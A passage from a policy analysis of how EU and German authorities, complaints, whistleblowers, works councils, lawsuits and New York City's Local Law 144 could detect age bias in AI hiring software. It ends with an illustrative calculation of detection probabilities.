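In their worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers are nearly locked in and there are no independent audits, the vendor meets the minimum documentation requirement, which reduces the probability to 37%. It falls to 27% if customers can switch more easily, and to zero if there are also independent audits. These figures are only illustrative, because the model sets nearly all the other quantities to 1. In the model, incident reports help by giving the regulator evidence that the vendor doesn't control, and they help more when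 they cover a larger share of the harm. They cover almost none of the harm from a bias that nobody notices.

The opposing argument is that reporting exposes the employer to a sanction. An employer that finds the age effect must stop using the software, and at five minutes per CV its staff would then spend about 167 hours a year reading 2,000 applications. It would also have created evidence for any rejected applicant who sues. An employer that never compares the figures avoids both problems. If inspectors reached one employer in a hundred each year and fined it €200,000, also an invented figure, an employer that never checked would pay an average of €2,000 a year in fines.

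The Omnibus leaves this incentive in place, since it allows deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. Penalties are also uneven. The Act's main list of fines covers deployers' duties under Article 26 but not providers' incident reports under Article 73, so each country sets its own penalty for providers that fail to report incidents. By contrast, the AI Office can fine the providers it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them.

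Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk for firms that report. The US aviation regulator normally does not penalize pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. Article 73 offers firms no such protection. A reduced fine for early reports would be easy to justify. Full immunity would go too far, because an employer could discriminate for years and then report itself the day before an inspection.

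Protection would encourage firms that know of a problem to report it. To reach firms that don't know of one, the law would have to make them report figures on a fixed date, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The EU's pay transparency directive does this for wages by requiring employers with at least 150 workers to report the pay gap between women and men from June 2027. The AI Act contains no such duty for hiring outcomes. The Commission could encourage something similar by writing its monitoring template so that vendors collect yearly data on their customers' invitations by age and sex, although vendors would be free to use a different plan.

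## Complaints, whistleblowers and other reports from people

Firms report a failure only after somebody inside has noticed it, and nobody at the employer in the example has. An authority may still hear of the age effect from a rejected applicant, a member of staff, the works council, an equality body, a journalist or a lawyer. That person has to see some sign of the fault and report it, and an official has to act on the report. Most of these people see only a small part of what the employer's records contain.

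### What a rejected applicant can find out

Most applicants don't know whether software ranked their CV. Article 26(11) of the AI Act should change that by requiring employers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as subject to a grace period. Applicants can expect the notices from December 2027, when deployers' other duties begin.

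A 58-year-old applicant would learn from a notice that the employer used software, but not that the software marked her down. To learn more, she can request an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current wording. This right applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

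A truthful answer might be that the software gave her CV 61 points out of 100, that recruiters read only CVs with more than 70, and that her career resembled those of successful past hires less than other applicants' careers did. The comparison with past hires would be a good clue for someone who knows how young the employer's staff are. But she has no other applicant's score to compare with hers. If 30 older and 30 younger applicants managed to find each other and pooled their answers, they might see a pattern.

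It is also uncertain who would make a reluctant employer answer. In *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, a statement to the German parliament for the federation of consumer organisations, Blinn (2026) pointed out that the notes to the German bill listed the authorities' tasks without mentioning Article 86. The federation thought the market surveillance authorities were responsible anyway and wanted the notes to say so. The Act's main list of fines also omits Article 86, so each country has to provide its own penalty.

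### Where a complaint goes

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a firm has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, even if they aren't a victim. A trade union or campaign group can therefore complain about a CV screener on its own, whereas under the GDPR it would usually have to find a rejected applicant first.

Complainants get less under the AI Act than under data protection law. A data protection authority has to handle every complaint, whereas a market surveillance authority only has to take complaints into account in its work and follow its own procedures. The authority can therefore set weak complaints aside and keep time for its own checks, but an applicant who complains has no clear right under the Act to learn the outcome.

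The authority could still act on one applicant's suspicion by asking the employer for a table of applications and invitations by age group, which would reveal the fault.

In Germany, complaints under the Act go to the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes them on to another authority where necessary. Blinn welcomed the single address because few consumers could work out which authority supervises which system, but criticised the government for deleting a requirement that the complaint system be easy to use. The federation also wanted complainants to keep using the same portal after the agency had forwarded a case, since they might otherwise have to start again by letter or fax. Germany's law on online platforms already lets complainants do this.

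The federation also objected that the government had cut the planned posts at the agency from 129 to 43. Of the 43, 5.8 are for complaints. At ten hours per complaint, those staff could handle about 920 complaints a year across all subjects, from hiring to unlabelled deepfakes.

The AI Office has its own complaint form, which people can use only for matters under the office's exclusive responsibility, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. If the vendor in the example had built its CV screener on its own general-purpose model, an applicant would have to complain about the vendor to the AI Office and about the employer to the Bundesnetzagentur. She is unlikely to know which model the software uses.

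B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet decided who would supervise the transparency rules, which had taken effect four days earlier. The previous government's bill had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the coming parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A 2025 law had already named authorities for the Act's bans, so the gap seems to concern only the newer rules.

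### New York City's hiring law

The closest thing to a direct test of a complaint system for hiring software comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance*, it was the first law in the world to make employers commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited every year. Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. These notices go further than those the AI Act requires. Employers that break the New York law risk a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

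The department relied mainly on complaints but received almost none. Law360 reported that it had none by early 2024. By June 2025, two years after enforcement began, it had received two, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of those two years. The auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures and tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, posing as job applicants with a complaint about a hiring tool. Only three of the 12 test calls reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

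The lost calls explain only a little of why there were so few complaints. If three out of four real complaints had also been lost, the two that arrived would mean people had made about eight, in a city with millions of workers.

The auditors then rechecked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The auditors did not establish how many would hold up in a legal case. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors attributed the difference to the department not having used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

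Both teams had the same documents, so the difference came from how they read them. This points to a risk for the German competence centre, because its help is useful only if inspectors ask for it or the centre offers it without being asked.

The choice of the 32 companies matters even more than the 17 findings. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had listed them because they had already published bias audits. The city therefore examined the employers that had done the most to comply, and none of the many for which *Null Compliance* had found no audit report. An EU inspector who checks only the vendors in the new database will likewise miss those that have not registered.

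The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

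The department's claim about widespread violations is hard to accept. The department received two complaints and checked only employers with published audits, so it had little chance of finding evidence of such violations.

Sources also disagree about the department's legal powers. Law360 wrote that the department could not open investigations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors thought the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The auditors' view seems better supported, since the department had checked 32 companies without having received a complaint about each one.

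The same department gets plenty of complaints about faults that workers can see. The Fair Workweek law requires fast-food and retail employers to give workers predictable schedules, and department officials told a hearing that they received 206 complaints about it in 2024 (citymeetings.nyc, *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years*, 2025). Workers notice immediately when a shift changes at the last minute. Applicants, by contrast, mostly don't know that an employer uses AI at all, because companies don't post their audit results, the journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, the US association of personnel managers.

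Even perfect enforcement in New York would have missed the employer in the example, because the city's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age. A vendor may also pool data from several customers for one audit, and the pooled figures could look fair even if one customer's settings were unfair.

The city may soon test this further. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department in 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division for complicated, data-heavy investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. If the department finds many violations while complaints stay rare, that will be good evidence for proactive checks.

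### Staff who know how the software works

The people who know the settings work for the employer or the vendor. A recruiter may remember who set the software to favour applicants who resemble past hires, and a support engineer at the vendor may have recommended that setting. Neither would see the age effect without comparing invitations across age groups. An analyst who had made that comparison and seen the managers ignore it would know what an inspector needs to know.

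Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive bans dismissal and other retaliation. If a whistleblower suffers a disadvantage after a report, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The directive also protects job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment.

eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which this protection applies to reports about the Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that reports linked to product safety, consumer protection or personal data are a separate matter. The directive already covered those fields, so an employee who reported the CV screener as a data protection problem could have had protection earlier.

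The AI Office has a confidential online tool for whistleblowers. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it is responsible, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the tool is for people who work with providers. The recruiter would therefore have to go to a national authority.

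An employee must also recognise that something is unlawful. A recruiter who hears that the software prefers candidates who resemble current staff may well think that is what the product is for. Until December 2027, the CV screener breaks none of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, though it may already break discrimination law.

A good tip identifies the firm and the software setting, and perhaps the date it was changed, so inspectors can skip most of the search, arrive unannounced and copy the settings and logs. They still have to protect the source, which is difficult if only three people know about the setting. One solution would be to send the same questions to 20 employers that use the product and treat the visit as part of a routine check.

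### Works councils

German employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the law requires the employer to tell the council in good time about planned uses of AI. If the council has to assess an AI system, the employer cannot dispute its need for an outside expert, but the two sides must still agree on the person and the fee. The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace.

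In firms with more than 20 employees, the employer must also show the council all applicants' documents before hiring someone, including those of rejected applicants. A council could use them to compare the ages of applicants who got interviews with those of applicants who didn't, and its expert could run paired CVs through the software. No other group outside management has comparable access to the evidence.

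Few councils are likely to make the comparison, though. Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces in Germany have a council, but these are mostly large, so councils represent roughly four in ten private-sector employees. Current employees elect the council, and it has more urgent work than checking why applicants didn't get an interview. It is much more likely to examine software that plans shifts or rates performance.

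If a council did find the age effect, it would probably negotiate. It has a say in the employer's selection guidelines, even if AI draws them up, so it could demand that the employer change the setting and produce a table of invitations by age every six months. These changes would help future applicants as much as an official order. But the market surveillance authority might never hear of the problem, and the vendor's other customers could keep using the same setting.

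### Equality bodies

An applicant who suspects age discrimination may think of an equality body before a market surveillance authority. Every EU country has at least one equality body. Germany's, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, received more than 11,000 requests for advice in 2024.

An adviser who hears from five older applicants about the same employer can see a pattern that no single applicant could see. Two EU directives of 2024, which countries had to put into national law by June 2026, also give equality bodies the power to make inquiries and take part in court cases. But an adviser rarely gets five complaints about one employer, and applicants can seldom say which software the employer uses.

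An equality body that suspects discrimination can turn to the market surveillance authority for documents and tests under Article 77. This combination is promising because the equality body knows what counts as discrimination and hears from victims, while the market surveillance authority can enter the premises. In Germany, the 2.5 posts planned for the Anti-Discrimination Agency's cooperation on AI would limit how many such requests it could prepare.

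### Journalists and researchers

Press reports started three of the four data protection cases about workers, and engineers testing hired cars exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The journalists needed access to an insider, and the engineers needed access to the product. The AI Act gives researchers no right to an employer's data, so they can study real hiring decisions only if an organisation gives them access.

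*Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed applicants through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency, instead of looking only at the results. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference. An audit that compared only these totals would have stopped without examining the steps in between.

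The researchers found five disparities that did not show in the totals. Women reached the shortlist at about 79% of the men's rate for jobs with medium salaries, and at about 76% for full-time jobs. Salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

Totals can mislead an inspector looking for an age effect. A hypothetical employer, for example, receives 2,000 applications for warehouse and office jobs, 1,600 from younger people and 400 from people over 50.

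| | Younger applicants invited | Applicants over 50 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 120 of 600 (20%) | 42 of 300 (14%) |
| Office jobs | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Total | 170 of 1,600 (10.6%) | 45 of 400 (11.3%) |

Older applicants are invited less often than younger ones for both kinds of job but slightly more often overall, because most of them applied for the warehouse jobs, where invitations are more common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises New York's official guidance for ignoring this difference between overall results and results for each position, and recommends that agencies strengthen market surveillance. An authority that asks employers for a table by age group should therefore ask for a separate row for each type of job, which takes the employer little extra work.

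When researchers or journalists find a fault, they publish it, and the authority can open an investigation the same day. They can also explain the fault to the public better than an official notice usually does. But they choose subjects that interest readers or funders, so they may overlook a mid-sized firm that invites 20 fewer older applicants to interview each year.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can force a firm to hand over evidence. The best-known example for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which has been before a federal court in California since 2023. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs with employers that use software from Workday, a US supplier of personnel software, and were nearly always rejected without an interview. They allege that Workday's AI discriminates by age, and Mobley also alleges discrimination by race and disability.

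In 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can join. It then had to find out which employers had used the AI features. HR Dive reported that in July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on HiredScore, an AI product it had acquired after the case began. Workday objected to showing the plaintiffs a list of all its customers. The judge accepted that this could harm the company and had Workday send the employer list to an administrator instead.

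The plaintiffs also asked for the evidence that would show whether the software treats older applicants worse. On 29 May 2026 the court refused most of it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, set out the decision:

- Workday can keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
- Workday does not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to demand that data from them whenever it wants.
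- Workday must hand over the reports on its own workforce that it files with the US government, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the decision on applicant data rested on Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its data. Meanwhile, some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Three years into the case, the plaintiffs had a list of employers, held by an administrator, but still lacked the figures that an inspector could request in one letter.

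A market surveillance authority would be in a stronger position because it could demand both the customer list and the applicant data directly. The tests that the AI Act requires belong in the technical file, so the vendor could not keep them secret by having lawyers run them. The vendor could probably still have lawyers commission additional tests and claim that the results were confidential legal advice.

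Applicants in the EU have a harder time getting evidence than Mobley, because most European courts don't order firms to disclose documents as broadly as American courts do. An applicant only has to show facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. But in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in the case of an engineer named Galina Meister, that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired somebody else or why, though a refusal to give any information can count against the employer.

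The Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Lawsuits in Europe will therefore more often follow an authority's findings than lead to them.

### How likely is detection?

No one has measured how often any of these channels uncovers a biased hiring system, but a rough calculation can show which of them matter most. All the inputs below are assumptions. For a single channel, the chance of detection in a year is

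p = chance that someone sees the fault × chance that they report it × chance that the authority acts.

If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − Π(1 − p), where p is each channel's chance of working. Π(1 − p) is the product of 1 − p over all the channels, which is the chance that they all fail.

A somewhat larger employer than the one in the example might reject 600 applicants over 50 each year instead of 380. If 2% of them suspect bias, 1% of those complain, and the authority follows up half of the complaints seriously enough to find the fault, the expected number of followed-up complaints is 600 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.06 a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is slightly lower, at 5.8%, because some years could have more than one.

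| Channel | Assumptions | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.06 followed-up complaints expected | 5.8% |
| Works council | 20% see the fault × 30% report it × 50% lead to action | 3.0% |
| Random inspection | The authority inspects 1 in 200 employers | 0.5% |
| All three | 1 − 0.942 × 0.970 × 0.995 | 9.1% |

The inspection rate is close to the 57 investigations of 500 hours each, among 10,000 employers, that the Bundesnetzagentur's planned hours would allow. At these rates, the employer would have a 75% chance of running its biased software for three years without any authority finding out. For the original employer with 380 rejections, the yearly chance of detection drops from 9.1% to 7.1%.

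The table leaves out whistleblowers, journalists, equality bodies and lawsuits because there is hardly any basis for estimating their chances. If each had a 1% chance, the total would rise to about 13%.

Suppose now that every applicant gets a clear notice about the software, and that this raises the share who suspect bias from 2% to 20%. The expected number of followed-up complaints rises to 0.6, and the total chance of detection rises from 9.1% to about 47%. Doubling the number of random inspections instead would raise the chance of detection only to 9.6%.

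That result depends on employers sending the notices. In New York, investigators found notices at only about 3% of the employers they checked. At that rate, the average chance of detection would rise only to about 10%.

The total also depends on what share of suspicious applicants complain. New York's two complaints in two years suggest that 1% may be too high. If only one in a thousand complained, the total would be about 4% without notices and 9% with them.

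The authority's capacity could overturn the result. If 10,000 employers of this size sent notices and a fifth of their rejected older applicants became suspicious, the Bundesnetzagentur would receive about 12,000 complaints a year. Its 9,216 hours for complaints would allow 46 minutes for each. Without notices, it would receive 1,200 complaints and follow up 600. If it could still follow up only 600 of the 12,000, the chance of detection at any one employer would fall back to about 9%.

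Most of the 12,000 complaints would also concern employers with fair software, because applicants can't easily tell it from biased software. In the example, a fair system rejects 90% of older applicants and the biased one rejects 95%. Complaints would help more if the agency could sort them by vendor and look for products that came up unusually often.

Inspections look weak in this calculation partly because each one takes 500 hours. If the agency spent half of its market surveillance hours on letters asking employers for a table of invitations by age group and type of job, at 20 hours each, it could write to 712 employers a year. A given employer would have about a 7% chance of receiving one, and replacing the random inspections with these letters would raise the total from 9% to about 15%. The letters would work even if no applicant suspected anything.
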